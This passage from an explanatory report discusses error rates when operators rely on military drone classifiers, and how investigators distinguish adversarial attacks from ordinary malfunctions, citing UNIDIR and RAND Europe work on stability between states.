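A more accurate classifier could make the combined result worse. Suppose accuracy rises to 95%, but the operator now trusts the system more and accepts 60% of its wrong labels. With $b$ still at 2%, the combined error rate is 4.9%, up from 3.8%. Something similar may happen in practice, because a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people followed wrong automated advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

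A tester also cannot take the cadets' rate of 8.3% as $a$. The cadets could check the advice against clear visual features, whereas an operator in fog may have only the poor picture that the classifier mislabelled. In the experiment, the advice was also right or wrong at random, so wrong advice was far more common than it would be from a system that is 95% accurate. The acceptance rate may also depend on how many false alarms the operator has already seen and on whether the screen shows a second possible label. To estimate the combined error, testers have to observe operators using the system under realistic time pressure, with degraded data and with threats as rare as they would be in service.

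### Attack or malfunction

After a failure, the defenders need to know whether an enemy caused it. *AI and International Security* (2023), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, separates safety risks, which come from an AI system's own limitations, from security risks, which come from intentional attacks. A single wrong label may fit either category. If a classifier labels a strike "transit" while the sun is low, the cause could be glare or an adversarial pattern on the drone, and the output could be the same in both cases.

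RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), produced for the British Foreign Office, uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on military AI could affect stability between states. RAND found that ordinary malfunctions are hard to tell from deliberate attacks, which creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust. A state might retaliate for an attack that never happened, or dismiss a real one as a software fault. Even when a state is certain it was attacked, it may not know who was responsible, because non-state groups are also gaining access to the techniques.

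Knowing how often the classifier fails without an attack helps an analyst judge whether an attack caused a particular error. If an enemy manipulates one flight in 1,000 and succeeds half the time, attacks cause errors on 0.05% of flights. If ordinary faults cause errors on 1% of flights in bad weather and 0.01% in clear weather, attacks account for about 5% of errors in bad weather and about 83% in clear weather. An enemy who wants to avoid suspicion would therefore attack in bad weather.

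Investigators can also replay the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software. If the error disappears, the cause may lie in the timing or the network. If it recurs, they can remove possible causes, such as the glare or the pattern on the drone, one at a time. A pattern that changes the label would still not prove intent, because somebody may have painted it for another reason. This work takes time, and a commander may have to respond within minutes.

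RAND recommends reviews after serious incidents, information sharing with allies, and fallback options for when a system fails. It also calls for communication channels with adversaries, which a state could use to ask about a suspicious failure before responding.
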